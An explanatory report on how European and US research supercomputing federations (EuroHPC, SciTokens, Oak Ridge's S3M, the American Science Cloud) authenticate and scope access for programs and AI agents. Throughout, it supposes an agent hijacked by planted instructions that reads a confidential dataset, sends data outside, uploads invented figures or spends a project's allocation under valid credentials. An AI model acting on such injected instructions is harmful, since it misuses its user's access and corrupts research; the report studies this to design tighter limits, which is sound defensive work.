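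These stronger checks are part of the EuroHPC arrangement, but not every MyAccessID login includes them. GÉANT still describes identity verification and multi-factor authentication as pilot options for connected services in general.

### What the platform offers

Once EuroHPC's reviewers approve a project, its details pass automatically to the platform and the relevant machines. The project leader invites members, who register through the platform. They can then use several services:

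- An allocation portal shows their projects, the computing time available, and the address and username to use on each machine.
- A web interface provides notebooks, remote desktops and tools for managing files and jobs.
- A workflow service runs a sequence of steps across several centres. Users can control it through a web page, a command-line program or an API.
- A shared catalogue provides the same software on the connected machines.
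- SSH gives direct access to login nodes.

The portal uses Waldur, the software that also manages projects on Isambard. Its developers drew on Puhuri, which the Nordic countries and Estonia created to manage users and allocations on shared machines. LUMI needed a system like this because 11 countries operate it together. EuroHPC awards half of the computing time and the countries award the rest, each under its own rules. Belgium, for example, controls about 7.4%, and LUMI's central support team cannot extend a Belgian project's allocation.

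For SSH, GÉANT describes a login that does not require the user to have a key beforehand:

1. The user starts an SSH login in a terminal, which displays a link or a QR code.
2. The user opens the link, often on a phone, and logs in through MyAccessID with two factors. This authorises the waiting terminal.
3. As on Isambard, the login program exchanges an access token for a short-lived SSH certificate.
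4. The login node reads the MyAccessID identifier in the certificate and opens a session under the matching local account.

On Isambard, the certificate lists the user's project accounts, while in MyAccessID's design it identifies the person and each centre looks up the account. This suits a federation because the certificate authority does not need a record of how every centre names its accounts. But the limits on an agent then depend on how each centre organises its accounts. LUMI normally gives a person one account and a Unix group for each project, so an agent running under that account is not confined to one project, whereas on Isambard it would be.

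An agent that can use a user's certificate and the matching key can reach that user's account at every centre that accepts the certificate. The agent can also start the login itself and ask the user to scan the code.

### Which machines have joined

EuroHPC JU's *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform* (2026) announced access to "multiple operational" systems without naming them, and said the service would begin with new projects. LUMI's *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform* adds that LUMI is one of them. IT4Innovations explains how to link a platform identity to its local accounts, and NAISS's *How to login using the terminal* explains how EuroHPC users can log in to Arrhenius, a new Swedish machine. The developers had planned for the first release to cover most operational EuroHPC systems, but the announcement does not show whether it did.

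The platform is also due to include EuroHPC's AI Factories, 19 centres that help small companies and startups use AI. In December 2025, Öster scheduled their integration for the last quarter of 2026. On 29 October 2026, the EOSC EU Node, part of a European network of research data services, told its users that they could discover and access AI Factory resources through the platform, subject to EuroHPC's conditions. It did not say which factories had joined. The passport check will be more important for the AI Factories because many of their users will come from companies and have no university login.

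### Each centre decides what the user may do

MyAccessID UK states that the service handles authentication and identity assurance, while the computing provider remains responsible for authorisation. The EuroHPC platform adds project records and allocations, but the centres keep their own accounts and approval procedures. For instance, before a EuroHPC user can log in to Arrhenius, they must accept the local terms, and NAISS must process the request and create an account.

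The centres have good reasons to insist on this. National governments pay for much of the hardware and want a say in who uses it. A centre may also be liable for a breach of export controls or a data agreement, and it is unlikely to accept that liability for someone else's decision.

Local practice also varies widely. CINECA's *Access to the Systems* describes the Italian centre's own login, which issues a 12-hour certificate after the user enters a one-time password. HPC Vega's *EuroHPC Access* tells successful applicants to the Slovenian machine to send a data protection form and their public SSH key, which staff then copy into the identity system. Lanzanova lists among the project's difficulties the number of unwritten policies that emerged as federation work progressed, which software cannot apply consistently across centres until someone writes them down.

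The drawback is that the centres have no common language for detailed permissions that follow a user from one centre to another. The ten attributes in MyAccessID's specification cover details such as name, email, affiliation and assurance, but not permissions. The allocation portal adds which project a person belongs to, which machines the project may use and how much computing time it has. These are useful limits on resources and quantity, but they provide no way to specify across all centres that a program may only read one dataset and write to one folder.

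Users of the EOSC EU Node can move to the EuroHPC platform without logging in again, because both use MyAccessID. Sharing authorisation information between the two was still a future step in October 2026, so a researcher's permissions on the node do not yet carry over to the supercomputer.

Van Dijk and colleagues point to verifiable credentials as one possible improvement. These are signed statements that a person can keep in a digital wallet and present to a service. With agreed vocabularies, they could express a condition such as cancer research in a non-profit setting, which software could compare with a dataset's access rules. The access decision would then consider purpose, but only in broad terms. An agent could still present a valid credential for cancer research and then copy the data somewhere it should not go.

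### What the federation offers an agent

The European designs allow for users that are not people but give little guidance on them. Apweiler and colleagues say in a footnote that "users" can include agents and robots. AARC's guideline on identifiers says that subjects are generally, but not exclusively, natural persons. The blueprint's chapters on its layers and functions do not explain who should register an agent, who is responsible for it or how its permissions should differ from its user's.

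MyAccessID reserves usernames that begin with an underscore for service identities. GÉANT marks this feature as experimental and tells connected services not to rely on such features. Even if the feature were stable, a username would only help a centre recognise a program, and the centre would still have to decide what the program could do.

LUMI has gone further in practice by granting a few projects "robot accounts", which do not correspond to a person and have a specific purpose, such as bringing in data from an outside source. These accounts suit a fixed service because the centre knows in advance what the service should do. They would suit an agent less well if its work changed from day to day, and a project would need a separate account for each kind of task.

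The checks that make the platform trustworthy for people also make it awkward for software agents, which have no passports, for instance. Van Dijk and colleagues list among the requirements of research services that every account belong to one real individual, so that the service can hold somebody accountable. This rule has a strong justification because it prevents a group from hiding behind a shared login. But a user who has no approved way to register an agent is likely to let it use their own account, and the centre's records will then attribute the agent's actions to the user.

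Programs can already use the platform's workflow API. Lanzanova's plan for the rest of 2026 included extending authorisation to web APIs, which would help software use the federation without imitating a person at a terminal. This change would not limit an agent to its task unless the platform also offered permissions narrower than the user's.

Narrower SSH certificates could include some of those limits, as they could on Isambard. GÉANT mentions this option for MyAccessID's certificates, but the centres would have to agree on what each limit meant and enforce it on their login nodes.

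### When the university withdraws an identity

Van Dijk and colleagues explain that under SAML, the protocol used by both eduGAIN and Europe's cross-border electronic ID network, a service can check an identity only when the user logs in, and not again during a long computation. Suppose a doctoral student leaves her university while an agent is running a long job for her on one EuroHPC machine and has another job queued at a different centre. If the university closes her login, neither computing centre learns of it through the login system.

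Unless somebody intervenes, the effects are likely to be as follows:

| What the student or agent has | What happens |
|---|---|
| University login | Fails at the next attempt |
| MyAccessID record | Remains, and another linked login may still open it |
| Short-lived SSH certificate | Opens new connections until it expires |
| Permanent SSH key | Works until someone removes the key or disables the account |
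| Open SSH session | Continues until it ends or the centre closes it |
| Running job | Continues under the local account |
| Queued job | Can start if the local account and project remain active |

The result depends on the centre. If the student logs in with a short-lived certificate, the agent should be unable to open new connections fairly soon, unless the student has another linked login. LUMI's course notes from March 2026 still describe permanent SSH keys, which most users manage through MyAccessID. An agent with such a key could keep connecting after the university closes the student's account.

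Other rules would eventually take effect. MyAccessID asks users to refresh their affiliation every 12 months, so a centre could see an outdated one for most of a year. LUMI disables accounts that have no project and closes those that are inactive for several months. The inactivity rule may not apply in this case, because an agent that keeps working could make the account look active.

A person can act much sooner. The project leader can ask for the student's removal, and each centre can block her account and cancel her jobs. MyAccessID UK says that incident response begins with the project leader or the computing provider, who can involve the home university and MyAccessID. The persistent identifier lets one centre tell another exactly which user it means even if their local usernames differ, but each centre still has to block her access itself.

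Cancelling every job automatically would be a poor solution. The student may have moved to another university and still belong to the project, and stopping her job could waste weeks of computing. But if the university closed her login because someone had stolen her password, the centres should stop the work at once. A failed login looks the same in both cases, so the university would also have to tell the centres why it closed the login. If outside content hijacks her agent while she is still enrolled, the university has no reason to close her login.

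Jobs that contact other services are easier to cut off. *Token based solutions for SSH with OIDC*, a 2023 talk from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, points out that access tokens cannot be revoked and should be short-lived, so long-running jobs need fresh ones. The issuer can refuse each renewal. A job that has to fetch data from another centre every hour could lose that access within the hour if someone has told the issuer to stop renewing its tokens. A job that already has all its data on the local filesystem can run to the end without another token.

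## SciTokens: credentials that carry a job's permissions instead of a person's identity

The EuroHPC platform has no common way to specify that a program may read one dataset and write to one folder. Scientists who spread their jobs across American computing sites have been developing one, SciTokens, since about 2018. It gives a job a token that lists the data the job may use, instead of a credential that identifies the job's owner. Its developers designed it for batch jobs rather than agents, but it is an early and successful example of giving a program less access than its user has.

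### What a job used to carry

SciTokens came out of grid computing, where many separate centres run jobs for the same scientific collaborations. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) does this for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. A physicist may submit a job at one site, but the job may run at a second and read its data from a third, so it has to carry a credential.

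For nearly 20 years that credential was usually a proxy certificate, a temporary certificate that travelled with the job. The user signed it with a long-lived certificate that established their identity. Brian Bockelman, a SciTokens developer, explained in a talk that each service matched the certificate to a Unix account and allowed anything that account could do.

In delegation, a user gives part of their authority to a program that acts for them. A proxy certificate delegated far more authority than most jobs needed, because whoever held it could impersonate the user at every service that accepted it. A job sent to read one file might also be able to delete other files. An intruder on any machine where the job ran could copy the proxy and use it elsewhere until it expired. *CMS Token Transition* (Bockelman, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that proxies expired after a week at CMS,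 one of the collider's four large experiments.

SciTokens replaces the proxy with a capability, a credential that grants a specific right to whoever holds it, without conveying the holder's full identity or powers. A capability works like a cloakroom ticket, which lets the holder collect one coat without giving a name.

### How HTCondor supplies the tokens

Withers, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *SciTokens*, built the system into HTCondor, a scheduler that distributes large numbers of jobs over many machines. They based it on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without having their password. The design uses two kinds of token. The job presents an access token to the storage, while a longer-lived refresh token serves only to obtain new access tokens. A job goes through these steps:

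1. The researcher writes a submit file that lists the job's input data and the place for its output. A gravitational-wave researcher, for example, lists the stretches of detector data to analyse.
2. HTCondor's submit program authenticates the researcher to a token server and requests access to those data.
3. The token server checks whether the researcher may have that access. If so, it issues a refresh token, which HTCondor stores at the submit site, typically the researcher's own institution.
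4. When the job reaches a free machine, perhaps hours later, the software there asks the submit site for an access token. The submit site uses the refresh token to get one and sends it over a secure channel.
5. The job presents the access token to the storage server, which checks it and allows the read or write.
6. If the token is about to expire and the job still needs it, the remote machine asks for another.

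The refresh token and any credential that could impersonate the researcher stay at the submit site. An intruder on the remote machine can steal only an access token, which soon expires. This also works for long queues, because a job that waits two days gets a fresh token when it starts.

HTCondor can narrow the permissions further because it tracks what stage a job has reached. The researcher can specify separate tokens for staging in (copying the input to the machine), running, and staging out (sending back the results). HTCondor obtains the tokens for each stage only when that stage begins. A job that computes for three days can therefore run without permission to write to storage until the last few minutes. HTCondor can also request a token that works only from the machine running the job. To support more jobs, it can share one token among all jobs that need the same data.

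### Inside a token

The grid's own specification, the token profile that WLCG (2019) published, is compatible with SciTokens. Under this profile, the job that retrains the doctoral student's climate model might carry a token like this:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The climate collaboration's token server | Identifies who granted the permission |
| Subject | A code that stands for the student | Lets administrators trace or suspend a user |
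| Audience | One named storage server | Limits where the token is valid |
| Expiry | 20 minutes after issue | Limits how long it is valid |
| Scope | `storage.read:/climate/training storage.create:/climate/results` | Lists the permitted actions and directories |

The issuer signs the whole token, so a job cannot alter its own permissions. When a request arrives, the storage server looks up the issuer in its list of trusted issuers and checks the signature against that issuer's public key. The list also assigns each issuer an area of the storage, which prevents the climate collaboration from granting access to a medical project's files. The server then checks the expiry time and the audience, and finally compares the request with the scope. It allows the job to read anything below `/climate/training` but refuses a request for `/climate/confidential`, even though the student is allowed to read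 that directory.

If the student's hijacked agent had been running inside this job with no other way to reach the confidential dataset, the storage server would have refused the first read. The agent could still have sent the training data to an outside address, because the token does not control the machine's network connections.

The scope limits actions as well as paths. `storage.create` allows a job to upload new files but not to overwrite or delete existing ones, which requires `storage.modify`. An agent that found the disk full could not use the token above to free space by deleting the student's earlier results.

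Storage servers keep a copy of each issuer's public key, so they can check tokens without contacting the issuer every time. Because nobody can revoke an access token before it expires, the 2019 profile recommends a lifetime of 20 minutes and sets a maximum of six hours.

The profile could also grant more access than an administrator expects. A token's path overrides ordinary file permissions, so `storage.read:/home` allows a job to read every user's home directory, including those its owner could not normally read. A token may also list the user's groups, and the server is then supposed to grant everything that either the groups or the scope allow, so a token with a narrow scope can still give a job broad access.

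Permissions for computing are much coarser than those for storage. A token with the scope `compute.cancel` can cancel any job belonging to the issuer, and the issuer may be an entire experiment. No standard scope limits GPU-hours, so the student's limit of 200 would still have to be set in the scheduler.

### The first users

The Open Science Grid (OSG), which pools computing from universities and laboratories, mainly in the United States, adopted SciTokens early. Withers and colleagues reported in 2019 that 13 users had secured almost two million uploads with SciTokens over the previous year, from more than 2,000 servers at 60 sites. The users' jobs ran unattended on many machines, where a stolen proxy certificate would have been hardest to contain.

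The submit machine issued these users' tokens itself, under policies its administrator had set for each project, instead of following the full process described above. The trial was therefore good evidence that HTCondor could deliver and renew tokens on a large scale, but weaker evidence that it could fit them to each job.

IceCube, a neutrino observatory at the South Pole, later used the same mode. The configuration in *IceCube experience using XRootD-based Origins with GPU workflows in PNRP* (2023) allowed jobs to read and write one directory, `/production`, and named no particular server as the audience. IceCube's newer system comes closer to the original idea. In the example from *IceCube Takes Flight with Pelican* (2026), the user requests permission to read `/data/exp/IceCube` in the submit file and separately names the input to transfer. This permission fits the type of work more closely,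 but the directory may still hold far more than a single job needs.

### Replacing certificates across the grids

OSG had reason to move quickly because in June 2017 Globus announced the end of support for the open-source toolkit that OSG's certificate system depended on, as OSG's *Retirements and New Beginnings* explains. Paolini (2023) reports in *Migration from X509 to tokens* that OSG moved fully to tokens in February 2022. Since early 2023, Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, has used tokens to authorise all the grid jobs it starts, according to *Fermilab's Transition to Token Authentication* (2025).

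WLCG also started in 2017 but is still partway through the change. In September 2025, *Progress in the WLCG Transition to Tokens* (Litmaath, 2025) reported that roughly half of the ATLAS experiment's production file transfers used tokens, compared with 5% for CMS. Storage systems did not yet support tokens for tape. The plan was for CMS to run grid jobs with tokens alone by the third quarter of 2026, and for WLCG to finish phasing out user certificates in early 2028.

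Until then, many jobs carry both credentials. For example, CMS had set up its jobs to retry a failed token upload with a proxy certificate. Carrying both is sensible for reliability, but it postpones much of the security benefit, because an intruder who takes over such a job can use the broad proxy instead of the narrow token.

Even with tokens in place, the experiments have chosen very different limits. Ellis and Elmsheuser (2026), in *Introduction and News*, listed the ones in use for data management in June 2026:

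| Experiment | What a read token covers | What a write token covers |
|---|---|---|
| ALICE | One file in one place | One file in one place, for one user |
| ATLAS | Any file in one place | One file in one place |
| CMS | Any file in any place | One dataset, at any site |
| LHCb | One file in one place | One file in one place |

ALICE has issued its own kind of token for two decades, according to Litmaath, so the idea of a narrow grid credential is older than SciTokens.

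ATLAS and CMS restrict writing more tightly than reading. This makes sense if an experiment's members can already read most of its data, since an unwanted read then does less harm than a deletion. For that reason, Litmaath considers it particularly important to limit tokens with `storage.modify`. The student's climate project, however, has a confidential dataset that needs protection from reading, and a read token as broad as the one at CMS would not protect it.

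### Why operators widen tokens

Narrow tokens have to be issued in large numbers. CMS transferred an average of 900,000 files a day in 2024, and its transfer software needed seven tokens for each transfer. Bockelman and colleagues calculated that issuing separate tokens for each file would take more than six million tokens a day, or about 70 a second. Issuing one set per dataset would reduce that to between 40,000 and 50,000 a day.

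*WLCG transition from X.509 to Tokens* (Dack, Agostini and colleagues, 2025) reports that during a large trial in February 2024, transfers could wait in a queue for days, and repeatedly exchanging and refreshing their tokens overloaded some services. CMS responded by issuing tokens for whole datasets. ATLAS kept a token for each file but made it last several days, far longer than the six hours in the 2019 profile. WLCG published a revised profile in September 2025 with what Litmaath called more realistic lifetimes.

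Later tests issued about 900 tokens a second, so the average load need not be an obstacle. Outages are a greater worry. Bockelman and colleagues estimate that CMS could tolerate a few days of token-server downtime a year if tokens lasted a week, but that one-hour tokens would need the service to be up 99.7% of the time. In the meeting notes *CMS Audience for storage*, one participant also warned that specific tokens cause real trouble when operators debug failed transfers, and argued against making tokens more specific just because it is possible.

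Doidge (2026), in *Results from the Token Usage Risk Assessment*, treats scope, audience and lifetime as settings that operators can trade against one another. For example, a token that has to last for days is less dangerous if it only gives access to one file on one server. Such trade-offs are a reasonable way to limit the damage from a stolen token, but they help less against a hijacked agent, which may need a valid token for only a few seconds.

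### When the job is an agent

Tokens for batch jobs can be narrow because people know what a job needs before it starts. The submit file must already list the input data so that HTCondor can fetch them, and turning that list into permissions takes little extra work. File transfers are even simpler because the exact file and both locations are known. Schultz (2026) explains in *Integrating User Data Tokens in IceCube's Production Workflow Manager* that IceCube's system now collects tokens when someone first submits a dataset for processing, rather than while the jobs run, but that keeping the tokens fresh throughout processing was difficult.

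Some agent work fits this pattern. For example, if the student wants a model retrained on one named dataset, she can write the submit file herself and have the agent work inside the job.

But suppose she asks the agent to find out why the model performs badly in the tropics. The agent reads the training data, notices a gap in the rainfall records and looks for another dataset that might fill it. Nobody could have listed that dataset in the submit file, because nobody knew the agent would need it. With a narrow token, the storage server refuses the request and useful work stops. A token for the whole project lets the agent continue, but it also lets the agent access the confidential dataset if a planted instruction tells it to. Within the project, this largely restores the old problem with proxy certificates.

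Doidge recommends that grid tokens for reading files should not allow their holder to list the contents of directories, so that a thief cannot browse for valuable data. This restriction doesn't hinder a batch job, which already has the names of its files, but it can hinder an agent, which often finds its data by browsing directories.

The agent could request another token each time it finds that it needs more access. The token server can check whether the student is entitled to the rainfall data, but not whether the agent needs it to answer her question. She could approve each request herself, but this has the same drawbacks as checking every command on Isambard. Some other proposals extend OAuth to give an agent its own mandate, while others predict the necessary permissions from the text of the task.

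An agent that submits jobs has more control over permissions than one that works inside a job, because it writes the submit file and chooses which permissions to request. If it works in the student's session, a planted instruction can lead it to list the confidential dataset as an input. The token server would then issue a valid, short-lived and narrow token for the wrong files, because the student is allowed to read them.

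The grid's operators already take the misuse of valid credentials seriously. Doidge's working group scored 11 threats by multiplying impact by likelihood, each rated from one to five. Leaked or forged tokens scored 8, as did improper data access by an ordinary user with a legitimate token, whether deliberate or accidental. The same misuse by a privileged user scored 12, tied for the highest score. For destructive operations such as mass deletion, the group suggested that sites might require a second factor or the agreement of two people. A similar rule could stop a hijacked agent from deleting an archive, but it would be impractical to apply to every file an agent writes.

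Limiting a token to the right path does not ensure that the data written there is correct. If the student's agent follows a planted instruction to replace some of the model's output with invented figures before uploading it to `/climate/results`, the storage server still accepts the file because the token's signature, expiry, audience and scope are all valid.

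## Oak Ridge's service mesh and the American Science Cloud: access for programs and agents

SciTokens work best when people know which files a job needs before it starts. Two linked designs from the US Department of Energy (DOE) are for cases where a program requests a supercomputer because the need arises while it is running. The Secure Scientific Service Mesh (S3M) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee gives programs a controlled way to submit jobs there. The American Science Cloud (AmSC) is a larger project to make one login and one set of commands work across DOE's laboratories. The developers of both list AI agents among the intended users.

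### Why programs needed another way in

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) runs the Frontier supercomputer. Users normally connect to its machines over SSH, and a person must log in to start each session. *Enabling Seamless Transitions from Experimental to Production HPC for Interactive Workflows* (Etz, Rogers et al., 2025) describes how this requirement obstructed LCLStream, a project that sends data from an X-ray laser in California to Oak Ridge for analysis while the experiment is still running. Software at the laser had to start jobs by itself, and it could not complete a login meant for a human. The team built an interface that let a researcher log in once, with multi-factor authentication, and then give their software a token. S3M, Oak Ridge's service mesh, grew out of that arrangement.

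A service mesh is a layer of software that carries messages between the services in a system and applies security rules to those messages. *Secure API-Driven Research Automation to Accelerate Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes how Skluzacek, Prentice and colleagues built S3M on Istio, an open-source mesh. Outside programs send their requests to a gateway. The services behind it report the state of the machines, run jobs and workflows, and set up temporary servers to stream data between an instrument and a job.

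Mutual TLS protects the traffic between these services. TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections, normally requires only the website to present a certificate proving its identity. In mutual TLS, both ends present one, so an intruder's program inside the mesh cannot simply pose as the service that submits jobs.

Administrators write the access rules in files that software applies automatically, an approach called "policy as code". They can review and test a change to a rule as they would a change to any other program. S3M also limits how fast a client can send requests, which could stop an agent from querying the queue ten times a second, as some processes did on Isambard-AI. The mesh logs every request from outside and the messages between its own services, so staff can reconstruct what happened.

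These are good defences against forged or excessive requests, but a hijacked agent may need to send only one request, correctly formatted and with a genuine token.

### One job submission

Suppose the doctoral student from the earlier example wants her agent to retrain the climate model at Oak Ridge. OLCF's *Get a Token* explains how she would obtain a token, and OLCF's *Compute* shows what the agent would send:

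1. The student logs in to OLCF's web portal, selects the climate project and opens the page for new tokens. The page is available only if OLCF has enabled S3M for that project.
2. She chooses an expiry time and the token's permissions. Submitting jobs requires a permission called `compute-ace`. A read-only version lets a program look at jobs without starting any.
3. The portal displays the token once. She copies it and stores it where the agent can use it.
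4. The agent sends a job request to the gateway with the token attached. The request specifies the project to charge, the queue, the number of nodes, a time limit and a working directory. It also contains the script to run.
5. S3M checks the user's identity and project membership, and compares the request with the project's allocation and the rules for the machine. It rejects the request at once if any check fails.
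6. If the request passes, S3M forwards it to Slurm, which queues the job and returns a job number. The agent can use this number to follow the job or cancel it.

The script is free text. In OLCF's example it prints a greeting, but it could also train a model or copy a dataset. The checks that Skluzacek and colleagues describe cover the user, the project and the resource, but not what the script will do.

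### What a project token limits

An Oak Ridge token covers one project, whereas an Isambard certificate covers all of a user's projects. The job runs under a special account belonging to the project, not the student's own. An agent with only this token cannot work in her other projects, and ordinary file permissions should keep it out of files that only she can read.

The drawback is that every project member's tokens map to the same account. The account name alone does not distinguish the student's agent from a colleague's, and one agent can probably cancel jobs that another submitted. To find out who was responsible, staff would have to trace the token by its unique identifier.

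According to OLCF's *Tokens*, a token can also be set to work only once or to start working at a later date, which would suit an experiment with a booked time slot. A single-use token is useful for restricting an agent because the agent could submit only one job with it. The student would then need another token to check on the job, and the job could still contain any script.

The user also writes a description for each token. The student could enter "retrain the model on the training dataset only", which would help anyone who later reviewed the project's tokens. But S3M would not stop a job that contradicted the description.

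Unlike SciTokens, S3M tokens can be canceled before they expire. OLCF can cancel one immediately because S3M keeps the permissions in its own records, and the token itself contains little beyond its identifier, description and starting time. According to OLCF's *Token Management*, a user can cancel a token on the portal or by sending a request with the token itself, so a developer could program an agent to give up its access as soon as it finished. The sample token in the documentation expires after 24 hours.

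Etz and colleagues want security policy to go further and evaluate users' actions for "appropriate use and intent". The published token and job formats don't state intent in a form that software could check. People at Oak Ridge do consider purpose at some points. For example, OLCF asks projects requesting its language-model service to explain how they will use it. That service also accepts S3M tokens, so an agent could run its language model and submit its jobs through the same gateway.

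### S3M in 2026

Skluzacek and colleagues presented S3M in 2025 as work in progress, available to internal users on selected clusters. They reported no security tests. By May 2026, OLCF had opened the main interface to all its users, but OLCF's *Overview* still described S3M as an early release for testing only and warned against relying on it for production work. The job submission guide listed four systems, which did not include Frontier.

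A draft policy, last updated in August 2025, makes the person who creates a token responsible for any misuse, even if accidental. Only project members with OLCF accounts may use the token. The policy has no separate category for agents, so in practice an agent counts as its user's tool.

### The American Science Cloud

DOE launched the American Science Cloud in October 2025 as part of the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI. Inder Monga, the project's deputy lead, told Berkeley Lab in July 2026 that the department's 17 national laboratories and 28 user facilities still required dozens of login systems and interfaces.

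The project's common identity layer lets people log in with an account from their own laboratory. AmSC's *Getting Started* lists identity providers at Argonne, Berkeley, Oak Ridge and SLAC. People without a supported login can apply for a separate AmSC account. As on Isambard, computing resources belong to projects with an approved scope, and the project leader approves each member.

The login relies on a virtual organisation, a group of people from different institutions whose membership is managed centrally. *The American Science Cloud (AmSC)*, by the project's product manager (Bard, 2026), describes its role in training a model. A user requests the training through a web page, a program or an agent, and the virtual organisation supplies the access tokens. Other services find a suitable machine, move the data there, launch the job and record how it ran.

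AmSC launches these jobs through an interface from an earlier DOE programme, the Integrated Research Infrastructure (IRI). According to AmSC's *IRI-API*, programs can use the interface to check machines, manage jobs and files, and look up allocations at every participating site. A developer whose agent already submits jobs at Argonne should therefore have much less to change to make it work at Berkeley.

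Facilities that share an interface can still grant different permissions. AmSC told early users that they would get access to the resources each facility had allocated to their accounts, so an agent could make the same request at every facility and get different results.

### What agents have already done

The project has tested agents on supercomputers. *ModCon and AmSC Interconnections* (Corley, 2026) describes a hackathon in April with more than 180 participants. In one demonstration, a researcher asked Claude Code, a coding agent, to train a small model to recognise handwritten digits on Argonne's Polaris supercomputer. The agent wrote the training program and the job script, authenticated itself, transferred the files, submitted the job and reported the result. This took under two minutes, without manual intervention.

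Another agent moved a program called MATEY from Frontier to Polaris. The agent built the software environment, fixed six errors and ran a training job in 55 minutes. Nobody could easily have written a narrow list of permissions for this work in advance, as they could for the digit-recognition job.

A third team submitted chemistry calculations to NERSC and managed the jobs through Discord, a chat service. This is convenient, but the team has to control who can post in the channel, because messages there are another route for prompt injection.

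Agents at the hackathon also sometimes could not tell a stalled job from a running one, because the interface did not report job status reliably. An agent might then cancel a healthy job or leave a stuck one waiting, and its token would be valid in either case. Better status reports would prevent more of these mistakes than stricter authentication would.

### Milestones and delivery

Bard set out four milestones for the first year. At a webinar in January, AmSC (2026) showed its early progress towards them, and later reports make it possible to follow the rest:

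| Milestone | Goal | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (January 2026) | One login across several supercomputing sites, with a first API | Login worked with accounts from two DOE facilities; the API's job and file functions were still placeholders |
| 6 months (April 2026) | Two or three research teams run complete workflows, from finding data to adapting a model | Teams ran agent-driven jobs on Frontier, Polaris and NERSC, but still needed an account at each facility |
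| 9 months (July 2026) | An early agent framework finds data, then trains and uses models across DOE and commercial clouds | Agents had demonstrated several of these steps in April, but general users had no such service in late October |
| 12 months (October 2026) | A pre-production service links laboratories and cloud providers | Approved Genesis teams could log in and use a gateway to language models |

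The use of Frontier in April shows that agents had a way to reach it, even though OLCF's public S3M guide did not list the machine. In *Intro to AmSC for HEP*, Childers (2026) confirmed in May that the IRI interface could submit jobs at Argonne, Oak Ridge and NERSC and supported limited file operations. Only DOE laboratories and people on an approved list had access.

The agent services fell behind the plan. In September, AmSC's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed agentic workflows among the things the gateway provided. At the end of October, AmSC's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* listed a chat page and a basic tool for building agents, but described agentic workflows as "planned but not yet active". The demonstrations show that an agent can do the work when experts are on hand, but the gateway's documentation is better evidence of what an approved team could use without them.

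Bard attributes many of the difficulties with federated identity to policy and governance rather than technology, and the project's record supports her. The login page worked early on, but in May Corley still listed separate accounts at each facility and a manually maintained list of approved users as gaps to close. A shared login does not oblige a laboratory to accept another laboratory's users, and EuroHPC's developers ran into the same problem with unwritten local rules. Some of the remaining work is ordinary engineering, such as automating the list of approved users.

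Corley calls a single AmSC token critical for the project's growth. It would be more convenient for users, but if it gave access to several supercomputers, it would also make a hijacked agent more dangerous. Separate accounts are inconvenient, but they currently confine some of the damage to one facility.

### Scopes and consents in Globus Auth

Both AmSC and Argonne's version of the IRI interface use Globus Auth for logins and tokens. The University of Chicago operates Globus Auth as part of Globus, a service researchers use to move large datasets.

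In Globus Auth, a scope names a type of access to a particular service, such as permission to manage file transfers. When an application first requests a scope, the user sees a page describing the request and can agree or refuse. The user's agreement is called a consent. Globus Auth then gives the application a token to present with each request to that service. DOE's *Globus Tools* (2026) shows users where to review their consents.

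Consents can limit an agent to particular services. If the student has agreed only to file transfers, the agent cannot use its token to submit jobs. But she gives her consent to an application rather than for a single task, so if she lets the agent manage transfers on Monday to fetch the training data, the same consent can cover a transfer of the confidential dataset on Tuesday.

DOE recommends client credentials or refresh tokens for automated work. With client credentials, the program logs in as itself, using its own identifier and secret. In a related arrangement at NERSC, a user registers a program and creates a key pair for it. HTCondor also uses refresh tokens to renew a job's access.

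Globus (2026) announced in April that it had expanded Globus Auth to support non-human agents, secure API access and user-configurable settings. An agent with its own identity is easier to recognise in the logs, and a centre can give it fewer permissions than its user. Proposals to extend OAuth develop this idea further. Someone still has to choose the permissions, though, and an agent with its own identity but all of the student's access could do just as much damage.

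### A week of work from one login

Access tokens at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) have a published lifetime of 48 hours. ALCF's software replaces expired tokens automatically for up to seven days, after which the user must log in again.

Suppose the student logs in at 9 a.m. on Monday and leaves her agent running on a laptop where it can use the saved login. The agent would need new tokens on Wednesday, Friday and Sunday mornings, and would get them without her help. It could keep sending requests until 9 a.m. the following Monday, 168 hours after she logged in. A thief who copied only the access token could use it for at most 48 hours, but one who also copied the saved login could keep getting new tokens for the rest of the week.

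During that week, the agent could do the following:

- **Run commands.** A job request can start a shell, the program that carries out typed commands, and pass it any instructions. At the speed of the digit-recognition demonstration, an agent could complete more than 5,000 small jobs one after another. At the speed of the MATEY work, it could complete about 180. Queues would reduce both numbers.
- **Spend the project's allocation.** About 300 GPUs running all week would use up the climate project's 50,000 GPU-hours, and would pass the student's intended limit of 200 after 40 minutes.
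- **Change or delete files.** The interface has functions for deleting directories and changing who can read a file. ALCF has temporarily restricted its file functions to users of two systems, but an agent that can submit jobs can put the equivalent commands in a script.
- **Work on other projects.** The student does not select a project when she logs in. The agent can ask for a list of her projects and name any of them in a job request, and the usual checks on that project then apply.

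As on Isambard, a job that the agent submits just before the login expires can start afterwards, so the week is not a firm limit either.

Seven days is reasonable for some research, because an experiment may run for a week and should not have to stop overnight until a scientist logs in. ALCF could shorten the period for agents that do less urgent work. That would limit how long a mistake could continue unnoticed but, as with SciTokens, would do little to stop a hijacked agent.

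### The task within the project

The student could give her agent a fairly narrow token at Oak Ridge. It would work only for the climate project, allow job submission but not data streaming, and expire the next day. S3M would also limit how fast the agent could send requests. Globus Auth can also separate access by service, but Argonne's tokens would let the agent reach more of the student's projects.

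None of these settings would distinguish the training data from the confidential dataset if both belonged to the climate project and the project's account could read them. They also would not record that the student wanted to use only 200 of the project's 50,000 GPU-hours. SciTokens can limit storage access to the training data, but the job formats at Oak Ridge and Argonne have no equivalent list of permitted files.

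The student could come much closer to limiting the agent to its task if Oak Ridge created a separate project for the retraining, with one dataset and an allocation of 200 GPU-hours. S3M's existing checks would then enforce both restrictions. But somebody would have to approve the project, copy in the data and set the allocation for a job that an agent might prepare in two minutes. If the agent then found that it also needed the rainfall records, the student would have to ask for a change.

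## PegasusAI Studio: agents that run under their user's account, and why valid credentials are not enough

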